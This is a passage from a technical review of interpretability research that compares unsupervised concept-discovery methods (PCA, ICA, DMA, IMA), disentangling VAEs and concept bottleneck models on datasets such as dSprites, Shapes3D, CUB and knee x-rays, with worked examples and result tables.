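| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular directions | None |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Any invertible linear mixture | None |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Any invertible linear mixture, with a faithful encoder | Each factor affects different pixels |
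| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | Any invertible linear mixture, with a faithful encoder | Factors have orthogonal effects, whose relative strengths vary between images |

**PCA** finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most. If a heart's position varies more than its scale, and the network encodes them in perpendicular directions, the embeddings form a long cloud whose long axis corresponds to position. If both vary equally, no single direction has the most variation. Leemann and colleagues consider a perpendicular encoding unlikely in practice.

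**ICA** (independent component analysis) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. If position and scale are independent and uniformly distributed, their values fill a square. A linear mixture turns the square into a parallelogram whose sides point in the directions the network uses to encode each factor. If both factors are normally distributed, the mixture forms a round or oval cloud with no sides, so ICA cannot identify those directions.

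**DMA** looks for directions whose pixel gradients do not overlap. The gradient of a concept score shows which pixels affect that score. Suppose one factor is the colour of a bird's head and another is the colour of its wings. The gradient for a mixture of the two covers both the head and the wings, so it overlaps with the gradient for either colour alone. DMA can separate the colours even if red heads usually occur with red wings, because its condition depends only on which pixels each factor affects. It would not suit the heart's position and scale, which affect many of the same pixels.

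**IMA** allows such overlaps as long as the effects are orthogonal, the same condition that helps VAEs separate factors. One example from Leemann and colleagues is a bar that changes in colour, width and vertical position. The extra condition on relative strengths rules out cases like a sky whose left and right halves have separate brightness factors with equally strong effects in every image. In that case, "brighten the whole sky" and "brighten the left, darken the right" are also orthogonal, so IMA cannot reject them. If the left factor has twice the effect in some images, the two mixed directions are no longer orthogonal there, and IMA can reject them. DMA can reject them even when the effects are equally strong, because both directions change the whole sky.

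DMA and IMA also need what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder. Its embedding must keep all the factors in linear form and must not respond to pixel changes that no factor could cause. This is a strong condition for a classifier, because its training does not require it to keep factors that the labels do not depend on.

### What correlation does

The restriction to uncorrelated or independent factors matters because real properties often vary together. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. A person can imagine changing either one alone, but tall people usually have longer feet.

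Suppose height and foot size are both normally distributed with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. A method that looks for independent coordinates will therefore return "overall size" and "height relative to feet" instead of the two original measurements.

Träuble and colleagues prove that this is a problem for generative models too. If the true factors are dependent but the model's prior treats its coordinates as independent, a model that matches the distribution of images exactly must mix the factors. A perfectly disentangled model would sample height and foot size independently, so it would generate too many tall people with small feet. The training objective can therefore score a mixed code higher than a disentangled one, whereas in the impossibility theorem the two score equally.

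The study covered 4,260 models, mostly VAEs, trained on data whose factors were correlated to different degrees. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, even the model with the best disentanglement score had one coordinate that followed the main trend and another that captured departures from it, much like the sum and difference above. Either adding a few labels after training or training on pairs of images could separate the factors.

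Leemann and colleagues tested whether their methods could separate such factors without labels. They introduced correlations between pairs of factors in Shapes3D, trained four kinds of VAE, and then applied the discovery methods to the latent codes. The table shows DCI scores for correlated floor and wall colours, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Its own coordinates | After ICA | After IMA | After DMA |
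|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.619 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.631 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

DMA gave the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of model and correlated pair. The improvement was at most 29%, but this score averages over all six factors, including the four that were not correlated. For β-VAE, the score for the two correlated colours alone rose from 0.58 to 0.87.

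The result depends partly on the measure and the data. The improvements were smaller or absent in several cases when measured by two other disentanglement measures. On photographs of a robot arm, neither DMA nor IMA helped consistently, and in some cases they made the code much worse. The VAE reconstructions of the arm were blurry, so the latent code may not have contained the missing details, in which case no choice of directions could recover them.

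### Results on classifiers

Leemann and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on Shapes3D, with an embedding of six numbers. The class depended on object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation, each reduced to two values. In the table below, s is the typical difference between the floor and wall colours on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

| Method | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | Uncorrelated |
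|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own coordinates | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

ICA did far better than DMA when the factors were uncorrelated, as the theory predicts. The embeddings of different classes form separate clusters, so their distribution is far from normal, which suits ICA. When the factors were correlated, DMA did better at every level. Its lead at s = 0.1 was only 0.026, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02, but was clearer at s = 0.15. ICA partly recovered at s = 0.1 because the two colours are by then so similar that they behave almost like a single factor.

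An analyst with no labels has to choose between ICA and DMA without knowing which column applies. The scores of the recovered concepts can't be used to tell whether the true factors are independent, because ICA makes the scores look as independent as possible either way.

Even 0.652 is well short of full recovery. One likely reason is that the network could discard information it didn't need to predict the class, which never depended on floor colour or object size and depended on other factors only coarsely.

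The last test used a ResNet50 classifier with an embedding of 512 numbers, trained on CUB. Leemann and colleagues extracted 30 concepts and computed how strongly each correlated with a matching bird attribute.

| Method | Best concept | Average of 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.535 |
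| DMA | 0.701 | 0.559 |

One DMA concept ranged from mainly black birds to white ones and matched the attribute "primary colour: white". ACE often found backgrounds, while ConceptSHAP found concepts that related to the birds but were hard to link to a particular part. DMA's average is the highest, but only 0.014 above that of ConceptSHAP, which has no guarantee of recovering the true factors. The comparison also favours concepts that are on CUB's list of attributes, and it can't show whether DMA recovered the true factors, because nobody knows what they are.

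### Which assumptions can be relaxed?

The assumption that the embedding is a linear mixture has gained theoretical support. Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that ordinary classification training recovers the true factors up to a linear transformation if the data are generated in a particular way. They also find that this holds approximately for simple classification tasks on disentanglement benchmarks.

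Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, add a condition on the size of the embedding. They assume that each class has a score linear in the factors and that these scores determine the label probabilities. Let n′ be the number of independent directions in the factors that affect the label. If the embedding has at least n′ coordinates, the part of it that the classifier uses is linear in the factors at the optimum. With fewer coordinates, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and Leemann and colleagues' assumption fails. In experiments with n′ = 8, nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones below eight coordinates, and the advantage disappeared at eight.

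Linear recovery still leaves the factors mixed, and Zhou and Klindt offer two ways to separate them. The first requires that factors and activations are never negative, that there are exactly as many neurons as factors, and that training favours small activations. A neuron then cannot encode z₂ − z₁, which is sometimes negative. It could encode z₁ + z₂, but this has a higher average activation than a single factor when both are scaled to the same variance, so training favours the single factor. Under these and some distributional conditions, each neuron encodes one factor.

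The second way relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few factors are active in any one image. Suppose stripes activate neuron 1, dots activate neuron 2, and a mesh pattern activates both equally. Activations of (0.7, 0.7) could mean a mesh, or stripes and dots together. If at most one pattern can be present, the pattern must be a mesh. More generally, if at most k factors are active at once, they can be recovered as long as no combination of up to 2k factors cancels out in the embedding. This allows a network to encode more factors than it has neurons, and the factors may depend on one another. It may also explain why sparse autoencoders often find readable features. But the theorem applies only once the directions that encode the factors are known. Zhou and Klindt use sparse dictionary learning to find these directions without labels in a separate step.

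Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, reach a similar result for language models. They show that a model's representation of a text is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text, provided that the text nearly determines the concepts. This holds however the concepts depend on one another. However, many unmixings fit the same representation, so they again add a preference for sparsity.

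The theory of Zheng and colleagues, which separates the concepts of sharks and turtles by comparing classes, works without assuming linearity. It assumes only that the relationship between concepts and images is smooth and invertible. It also requires sufficiently varied classes and concepts that are independent within each class. For example, wings and feathers go together across all animals, but the theory treats them as independent among birds. This assumption could fail for CUB, where males and females of one species may differ in several colours at once. Concepts unrelated to the class, such as lighting, need further conditions. The theory also concerns models fitted to the images and class labels together, so it doesn't guarantee anything about an already trained classifier.

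*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) starts from an existing encoder and doesn't require one invertible code for the whole dataset. The method looks for independent directions around a single data point, where a nonlinear encoder is easier to describe. It needs a measure of distance, which the encoder can supply, and the probability density of the data near that point. Cunningham has tested it only on artificial data with known sources, and estimating the density of real photographs would be much harder.

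All these results assume that the encoder retains the factors and that some property separates them, such as independence, distinct effects on pixels, sparsity or differences between classes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that even then, identifiability determines a family of equivalent internal structures rather than one correct list of concepts. An analyst with a few labelled images can check whether a recovered direction follows wing colour, while one without labels can look at the highest-scoring images and guess what the direction represents.

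## What happened when both were tested on the same data?

The experiments described so far use different data, measures and amounts of supervision, so their scores are hard to compare. In 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues ran methods from both traditions on the same images and reported three main findings. Concept bottleneck models and a weakly supervised VAE both needed a lot of labels. CME recovered a concept well only if the classifier's task depended on it. And the VAE had trouble with concepts that change few pixels. Other research supports the second and third findings, but the first seems to depend heavily on how a method uses its labels.

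### The set-up

Kazhdan and colleagues used reduced versions of dSprites and Shapes3D. In dSprites they kept every second position in each direction and every fifth orientation, leaving 3 × 6 × 8 × 16 × 16 = 36,864 images. In Shapes3D they kept all four shapes and about half the values of every other factor, leaving 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 14,000 images.

The bottleneck model has a separate softmax head for each concept. CME predicts concepts from a trained classifier's activations using gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. The VAE is Ada-ML-VAE, and Kazhdan and colleagues also trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the concepts from its latent code.

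| Experiment | Methods compared | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Data efficiency | Bottleneck model and VAE | The share of training images with concept labels |
| Concept-to-task dependence | CME and bottleneck model | How much the class label depends on each concept |
| Concept loudness | Bottleneck model and VAE | How many pixels a concept changes, and by how much |

No experiment includes all three methods, so there is no direct comparison of CME with the VAE. Kazhdan and colleagues list an unsupervised VAE among their benchmarks but report no results for it.

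The score in every experiment is accuracy, the share of images for which the predicted value is exactly right. This is harsh for a quantity such as position, because a near miss counts as wrong. All the tasks are classification, although the abstract also mentions regression. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the representation of one concept contains extra information about another, a flaw that *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) calls impurity.

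Most of the results appear only in plots, and the number of random seeds is not given in the text. This omission matters for the VAE because VAEs can vary widely from one seed to another. The choice of VAE may also matter, since Ada-ML-VAE did much worse than Ada-GVAE on the full dSprites dataset.

Kazhdan (2022) released code for the methods and datasets in *concept based xai*, but its documentation still listed the experimental set-ups as "to-be-added soon". Anyone repeating the comparison with this code would have to reconstruct the experiments from the paper's descriptions.

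### How many labels each method needs

In the first experiment, Kazhdan and colleagues labelled progressively fewer training images, giving the values of all the concepts for each labelled image. Both methods needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average accuracy passed 60%. That would be about 12,500 images for dSprites and 4,800 for Shapes3D if 85% of the images were used for training, the default in Kazhdan's code. The bottleneck model needed fewer labels than the VAE, probably because it is trained directly to predict the concepts.

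An average of 60% is well above chance. Random guessing on the reduced dSprites would get shape right a third of the time, scale a sixth, orientation an eighth and each position coordinate a sixteenth, which averages 15%. The same calculation for Shapes3D gives 21%.

Some of the remaining error may also be unavoidable. The eight orientations in the reduced dSprites are about 46 degrees apart, so a square looks almost the same after two steps and an ellipse after four. If a model can't detect these small differences, it has to guess among four orientations for a square and two for an ellipse. Even if it got the orientation of every heart right, its overall accuracy on orientation would be (1/4 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 58%, however many labels it had.

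The VAE's result is harder to interpret because labels are used at two points. The model needs pairs to learn its code, and the trees need concept values to interpret that code. Kazhdan and colleagues do not say whether the VAE could still train on the images without labels. This matters because unlabelled images improved the VAEs in the few-labels study.

Fokkema and colleagues looked at the second point separately. They start from a code that some other method has already disentangled, and ask how many labels it takes to find out which coordinate belongs to which concept. Their method has two steps:

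1. For each concept, fit a regression that predicts its value from all the coordinates. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful coordinates to zero.
2. Choose the one-to-one matching of concepts and coordinates with the largest total weight.

Suppose the regression for position gives weights of 0.8 and 0.3 to the first and second coordinates, and the regression for scale gives 0.1 and 0.9. Matching position with the first coordinate and scale with the second gives a total weight of 1.7, while the opposite matching gives 0.4. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the number of labels sufficient for a correct matching grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts, provided the coordinates are not too strongly correlated.

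The tests used codes that several models produced for two datasets, one of artificial time series and one of rendered 3D objects that change over time. The table shows the share of wrong matches for the simplest version of the method, followed by R², the share of the variation in a concept that its matched coordinate explains.

| Data and model | Wrong matches, 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R², 1,000 labels |
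|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Time series, identifiable VAE | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.27 |
| 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |
| 3D objects, identifiable VAE | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.47 |

A hundred labels were often enough to find the right coordinates. But in the second row, R² was only 0.28 even with 10,000 labels, so the problem there was the code or the simple regression, not a shortage of labels. A neural network reached only 0.31, which suggests the problem was the code. Kazhdan and colleagues' VAE may have had a similar problem. If its code still mixed the concepts, the trees would have had to learn to separate them, which takes many more examples than matching each concept to a coordinate.

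Bottleneck models can also make better use of a few labels. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a version that learns from images both with and without concept labels. With one labelled photograph for each of the 200 species in CUB, it predicted 89.0% of the concepts and 66.7% of the species correctly. That was 6.6 and 7.4 percentage points better than a competing bottleneck model in the same setting.

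The 89% is not comparable with the 60% on dSprites. Each CUB concept is a yes-or-no question, and most answers are "no" for any given bird, so a model that always predicted "no" would already have fairly high accuracy. CUB is also unusually well suited to learning from a few labels. Its cleaned labels describe the species, so one labelled crow provides the labels for all crows. In dSprites, knowing the position of one heart does not help to predict the position of the next. Still, these results make it unlikely that 40% is a general requirement of either tradition. It more likely reflects the particular training methods that Kazhdan and colleagues used.

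### Concepts the task does not need

CME needs far fewer labels because it starts from a classifier that has already learned from class labels. In the second experiment it received concept labels for 500 images, 1.4% of the reduced dSprites and 3.6% of the reduced Shapes3D. Kazhdan and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained on three tasks, which depend less and less on the exact concept values:

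| Task | When the dSprites label is "yes" | Best possible shape accuracy from the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | No yes-or-no label; the classes are square, ellipse and heart | 100% |
| Heart or not | The shape is a heart | 67% |
| Exclusive-or | Exactly one of these is true: the shape is a heart, or the scale is one of the three largest | 33% |

The percentages in the last column follow from the three shapes being equally common. In the second task, someone who knows only the label is always right about the hearts, which are a third of the images. For the other two thirds, they guess between square and ellipse and are right half the time, so their overall accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

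For the third task, divide the images into six equally common groups:

| Label | Groups |
|---|---|
| Yes | Small hearts, large squares, large ellipses |
| No | Large hearts, small squares, small ellipses |

Each label covers one group of each shape, so knowing the label doesn't help in guessing the shape, and a guess is right a third of the time. The label helps a little with scale, since two of the three "yes" groups are large. Someone who always guesses one of the three large scales for "yes" and one of the three small ones for "no" will be right 2/3 × 1/3 = 22% of the time, compared with 17% without the label.

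CME's results followed this pattern. It predicted the task label accurately in all three cases, but its accuracy on the concepts fell as the label depended less on their exact values. A shape predictor that recognises every heart but can't tell squares from ellipses would score only 67% on shape, but it would still provide enough information to decide whether a shape is a heart.

CME's poor accuracy on squares and ellipses may be informative to an analyst who wants to know what the classifier has learned, because the classifier's task didn't require telling the two shapes apart. But it is a serious limitation for an analyst who wants a low-effort way to annotate images with concepts.

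Kazhdan and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on all the concept labels to provide an upper bound, while CME had 500. The experiment therefore shows how CME's performance changes with the task, but not which method would be better with the same number of labels.

### Why a classifier may keep more than it needs

CME could exceed the percentages in the table because it uses activations from inside the classifier. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so information about shape can only stay the same or shrink on the way to the output, and an early layer may contain much more of it than the label does.

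The exclusive-or task requires some of this information. Suppose the network computed the answer in one step by adding a weight for "heart" to a weight for "large" and checking whether the total passes a threshold. A small square gets neither weight and must stay below the threshold, so the threshold must be above zero. A small heart and a large square must each pass it. But then a large heart, which gets both weights, passes it by even more, although the correct answer is "no". The network therefore needs at least one intermediate step that depends on both shape and scale.

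Other information may remain in the network because it doesn't hurt performance. A unit that responds to the notch at the top of a heart may also respond differently to a square's corner and an ellipse's curve. If later layers don't use that difference, ordinary training is unlikely to remove it. However, a small predictor trained on only 500 labels may not learn to detect it.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images with ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks to classify one of these properties while the other two varied independently. They then fitted a linear classifier to the activations in the upper layers to measure how well it recovered each property.

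Before training, all three properties could be recovered well above chance, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training improved accuracy on the property the network had to classify, unless accuracy was already perfect. It reduced accuracy on the other two, but they stayed above chance. In the architecture where several upper layers were compared, the properties the network didn't have to classify were easiest to recover at the end of the convolutional layers and became harder to recover in later layers.

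*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) suggests a similar pattern in a network that must report a target's direction and ignore distracting objects. The network appears to suppress irrelevant information gradually from shallow to deep layers.

These experiments support Kazhdan and colleagues' main finding and show why the loss of a concept is usually partial. But a network can also neglect a property that predicts the label. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on data in which two properties always occurred together, so that either one was enough to predict the label. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture, in the same order as before training. Sometimes the neglected property was harder to recover than in an untrained network. In some cases, an easy property that only partly predicted the label suppressed a harder one that predicted it better.

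This can't happen in Kazhdan and colleagues' second experiment, because the factors in their datasets are independent, but it could easily happen with birds. If black wings and a thick bill both identify a species, a classifier may learn to use the wings and mostly ignore the bill. CME would then predict bill shape badly, even though the label depends on it as much as on wing colour.

### Loud and quiet concepts

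A VAE trained without class labels has no classification task that could make it discard a concept, but it has to reconstruct every pixel, and some concepts affect many more pixels than others. Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept loud if changing its value changes the raw input a lot, and quiet if it changes the input only a little.

Suppose an image shows a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background, where white is 1 and black is 0. Every pixel that switches between black and white adds 1 to the squared error. If the square moves ten pixels to the right, 100 pixels turn black and 100 turn white, so the squared error is 200. If it instead grows to 11 by 11 pixels with one corner in place, 121 − 100 = 21 pixels turn white, so the squared error is 21.

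| Change | Squared error between the two images |
|---|---|
| Move the square ten pixels | 200 |
| Move the square one pixel | 20 |
| Enlarge it from 10 × 10 to 11 × 11 | 21 |

Suppose the model trains on only two equally common images. If the code doesn't distinguish them, the decoder minimizes its error by outputting their average, which is grey (0.5) at every pixel where they differ. Each of these pixels then has a squared error of 0.25. Ignoring a ten-pixel move gives a total squared error of 200 × 0.25 = 50 per image, while ignoring the enlargement gives 21 × 0.25 = 5.25.

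Distinguishing the two images also adds a KL penalty, because the code has to carry information about which image it represents. This penalty is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 on average. If the VAE minimises the squared error plus β times the KL penalty, then with β = 1 both position and scale are worth encoding. With β = 10, the weighted penalty rises to at least 6.9, so the best model would still encode position but leave out scale. With a weaker penalty the VAE can learn both, but at first learning position reduces the loss much more than learning scale.

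A bottleneck model's concept loss, by contrast, does not depend on how many pixels a concept affects. If the model gives the correct scale a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether scale affects few pixels or many. A concept that affects few pixels may still be harder to detect.

To test this, Kazhdan and colleagues made two versions of dSprites, each with four horizontal and four vertical positions. The positions were 0, 10, 20 and 30 in one version and 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the other. Shape, scale and orientation had the same values in both. The VAE was considerably less accurate on these three concepts when trained on the version with widely spaced positions. The bottleneck model was much less affected. Only the positions differed between the versions, so they must have caused the difference in accuracy.

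Training the VAE on pairs did not prevent the problem and may have made it worse. Ada-ML-VAE's threshold depends on the largest divergence, so a big change in position could raise the threshold enough that the model averages away a smaller change in scale. Kazhdan and colleagues did not check whether this happened.

They also tested colour, by adding a concept with two values to dSprites. The first colour was always green, with red, green and blue values of (0, 1, 0), and they varied the second:

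| Second colour | RGB values | Squared difference from green, per pixel | For a 100-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 300 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 200 |
| Turquoise | (0, 1, 0.85) | 0.72 | 72 |

The VAE learned the colour concept much more accurately with some pairs of colours than with others, even though the concept and the number of examples were the same in all three datasets. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that this has implications for fairness.

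The Shapes3D experiment is harder to interpret. Two of its three versions differ only in whether the objects are small or large. This changes the loudness of scale, because enlarging a larger object changes more pixels. Enlarging a square from 20 to 21 pixels a side changes 41 pixels, almost twice as many as enlarging it from 10 to 11. But the third version also has different numbers of values for several concepts. The values listed for it would give at least 30,000 images, not the stated 16,000, so it may not have had the same number of images as the other two.

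### Measuring loudness

Michlo, Klein and James measured loudness across whole datasets in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. For each factor, they drew at least 50,000 pairs of images that differed only in that factor and computed the mean squared error between the two images. Since dSprites images are black and white, multiplying this by 4,096 gives the average number of pixels that change.

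| Factor in dSprites | Mean squared error | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | 0.058 | 239 |
| Horizontal position | 0.056 | 229 |
| Scale | 0.025 | 102 |
| Shape | 0.021 | 88 |
| Orientation | 0.017 | 70 |

This matches the order in which a VAE learned the factors in a 2017 experiment that gradually increased how much information the code could carry. The differences are larger in Shapes3D, where wall colour affects the image almost ten times as much as orientation does.

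*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes orientation, the dSprites factor that changes the image least, as the one researchers considered hardest to disentangle. The symmetry of squares and ellipses probably adds to the difficulty.

A factor that changes many pixels can also be difficult for a VAE if the pixel error doesn't reflect the order of the factor's values. Michlo and colleagues created a dataset called XYSquares to show this. Each image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 by 8 pixels, on a grid whose positions are eight pixels apart. Moving one square changes 128 pixels, whether it moves a single step or across the whole image. The error therefore doesn't train the VAE to place neighbouring positions close together in its code.

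Both β-VAE and Ada-GVAE scored extremely poorly on XYSquares, even though Ada-GVAE learned from pairs. The scores improved when Michlo and colleagues moved the grid positions closer together, so that neighbouring squares overlapped. They also improved when the researchers kept the original images and added a loss term that compares heavily blurred copies of the input and the reconstruction. Blurred squares overlap more when they are closer together, so this term reflects distance. Because only the loss changed in the second experiment, its result is strong evidence that the pixel loss caused the problem. But this fix works because the researchers knew that position mattered, and someone with unlabelled data may not know which distances the loss should reflect.

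The same problem may have affected Kazhdan and colleagues' version of dSprites in which position had a large effect on the pixels. A square 10 pixels wide changes 200 pixels whether it moves by 10, 20 or 30. Their VAE may therefore have struggled partly because of the size of that effect, but also because the pixel error did little to help it arrange the positions.

### Reconstruction and recognition in photographs

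These images have plain backgrounds and few factors. In photographs, a model has to reconstruct much more that is unrelated to the concept of interest. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how much this keeps a model from learning what it needs to recognise objects. They used PCA to split small photographs into components, ordered by how much of the pixel variation each explains. They then trained a classifier on images that contained only some of the components.

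Images made from the top components, which explained 90% of the pixel variation, gave an accuracy of 45%. Images made from the bottom components, which explained 20%, gave 55%. The two sets overlap, so their shares of the variation add up to more than 100%. Autoencoders learned the top components first and the bottom ones last. This is the same bias as in Kazhdan and colleagues' experiment, except that here the components that explained less of the variation were more informative.

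The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with realistic backgrounds, finer distinctions between classes and higher resolution. Kazhdan and colleagues' datasets may therefore understate the problem for a dataset like CUB, where leaves and sky can cover many more pixels than the markings that identify a bird. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) adds that reconstruction can also reward a model for encoding noise and other details irrelevant to its later use.

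A good reconstruction is also a poor guide to whether the model has learned the quiet concepts. Balestriero and LeCun found that models with the same reconstruction error had accuracies from 50% to almost 90% when classifying photographs into ten classes. They prove that hiding parts of the input and training the model to fill them in can reduce this mismatch between reconstruction and recognition, while adding ordinary Gaussian noise does not. The benefit depends on the dataset and on the shape and size of the hidden parts, which are difficult to choose well without knowing what the model will have to recognise.

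## What does each approach cost on classification and regression tasks?

A network that predicts only through named concepts can lose information needed for its task. If the concepts for dSprites are just shape and scale, the label predictor cannot determine whether a heart is on the left or the right. A VAE's code, by contrast, will usually contain the heart's position even if the task is only to recognise shapes, so the predictor must learn from its labelled examples to ignore position.

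### Grading knees and identifying birds

Koh and colleagues compared their bottleneck models with standard networks trained on the same images. Grading x-rays was a regression task, so the table gives the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, it gives the share of photographs the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | X-rays, error in grades | Birds, wrong species |
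|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the x-rays. The sequential and joint models had about 5% less error than the standard network, a larger difference than the variation between random seeds. On the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two bottleneck models' error rates were over six points higher.

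The last row is the fairest comparison for the bottleneck, because that network was trained on the same concept labels but could also use other information. On the birds it beat even the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points, so the labels helped but forcing every prediction through the concepts hurt. On the x-rays it did about as well as the bottleneck models, which suggests much of their advantage over the standard network came from the extra labels.

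The two tasks also differ in how closely the concepts relate to the answer, so these results don't show that bottlenecks suit regression better than classification. Radiologists use features such as bone spurs to assign the arthritis grade. Koh and colleagues also adjusted the task to fit the concepts by merging grades 0 and 1. The dataset records most of the features only for patients who had at least grade 2 arthritis in one knee at some point, so the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. On the original five-grade scale, the bottleneck models would probably have compared less well.

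Concept labels can also reduce the number of training images a task needs. With about a quarter of the x-rays, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of them. On the bird images, the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the standard network when data was scarce, and the other two concept models were less accurate throughout.

Koh and colleagues analyse this advantage in a simple linear case, where the concepts depend on the input, the target depends on the concepts, and both contain noise. Let d be the number of values in the input, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and the target. With a very large training set, an independent bottleneck satisfies

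excess error of bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Excess error is the part of the error that more training data could remove. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, a target noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about 0.5. A few concepts with little noise are therefore very useful, but the formula assumes that they contain everything the target depends on.

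The loss in performance also varies between experiments on the same bird dataset. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared several kinds of bottleneck with an unrestricted network. Their set-up differed from that of Koh and colleagues, so the figures are comparable only within the table. AwA2 is a collection of photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

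| Model | Birds, correct | AwA2, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Joint, soft concept values | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Independent, soft concept values | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Joint, hard concept values | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Independent, hard concept values | 64.4% | 83.6% |

The best of these bottlenecks was 21 points behind on the birds but less than two points behind on AwA2. Better training can also narrow the gap. On aPY, a dataset of object photographs, penalizing unnecessary information in the concepts raised a joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the unrestricted network's 86.6%.

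### When corrections and new backgrounds change the ranking

The main practical benefit of a bottleneck, which the comparison so far leaves out, is that a person can correct the concepts it predicts. With just two concepts corrected, the x-ray models had an error of about 0.3, well below the standard network's 0.441. Corrections were less effective when the label predictor was replaced with a single linear layer, even though the models were about equally accurate before any corrections. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

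The bird models' accuracy didn't rise much until the simulated expert had corrected several groups of attributes, partly because the expert corrected the groups in random order. In both tasks the gain requires human effort, and a radiologist who grades ten features of a knee has already done much of the work of grading the arthritis.

Bottleneck models also did better than the standard network when the background no longer helped identify the bird. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, for training, then reassigned the backgrounds in the test images. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so a network sees that concept against many backgrounds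 and is less likely to confuse it with any of them. Koh and colleagues deliberately made the backgrounds as misleading as possible, and they do not expect every set of concepts to help in this way.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Missing concepts probably do not explain the strict models' errors on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats the 112 attributes as complete because their true values determine the species. But the independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph. The joint model did little better, at 3.1%, so its higher species accuracy probably comes mostly from extra information in its concept values.

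Such extra information matters even more when a concept is missing. Suppose two equally common species differ only in the colour of a ring around the eye, which nobody annotated. An independently trained label predictor is trained on identical concepts for both, so it can only guess between them. Even if the concept predictor happens to give slightly different probabilities for the two species, the label predictor hasn't learned to use that difference. A sequential model can learn to use it, unless the model rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1. However, the concept predictor isn't trained to produce such a difference.

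Joint training does encourage this. Both species have black wings, and the concept predictor might give "black wings" a logit of 4 for each. If it lowers the logit to 2 for one species, it still predicts black wings, and the label predictor can now tell the species apart:

| | Both logits 4 | Logits 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept loss | 0.018 | 0.073 |
| Concept loss × 0.01, the weight used for the birds | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
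| Lowest possible label loss | 0.69 | Close to 0 |

The model predicts the concept almost as well as before and the label much better, but its value for "black wings" also encodes the colour of the eye ring.

Adding more concepts can make a network less accurate. Koh and colleagues removed eight x-ray features that were absent from at least 95% of the training images. The network had too few examples to learn them, and including them made its grades less accurate.

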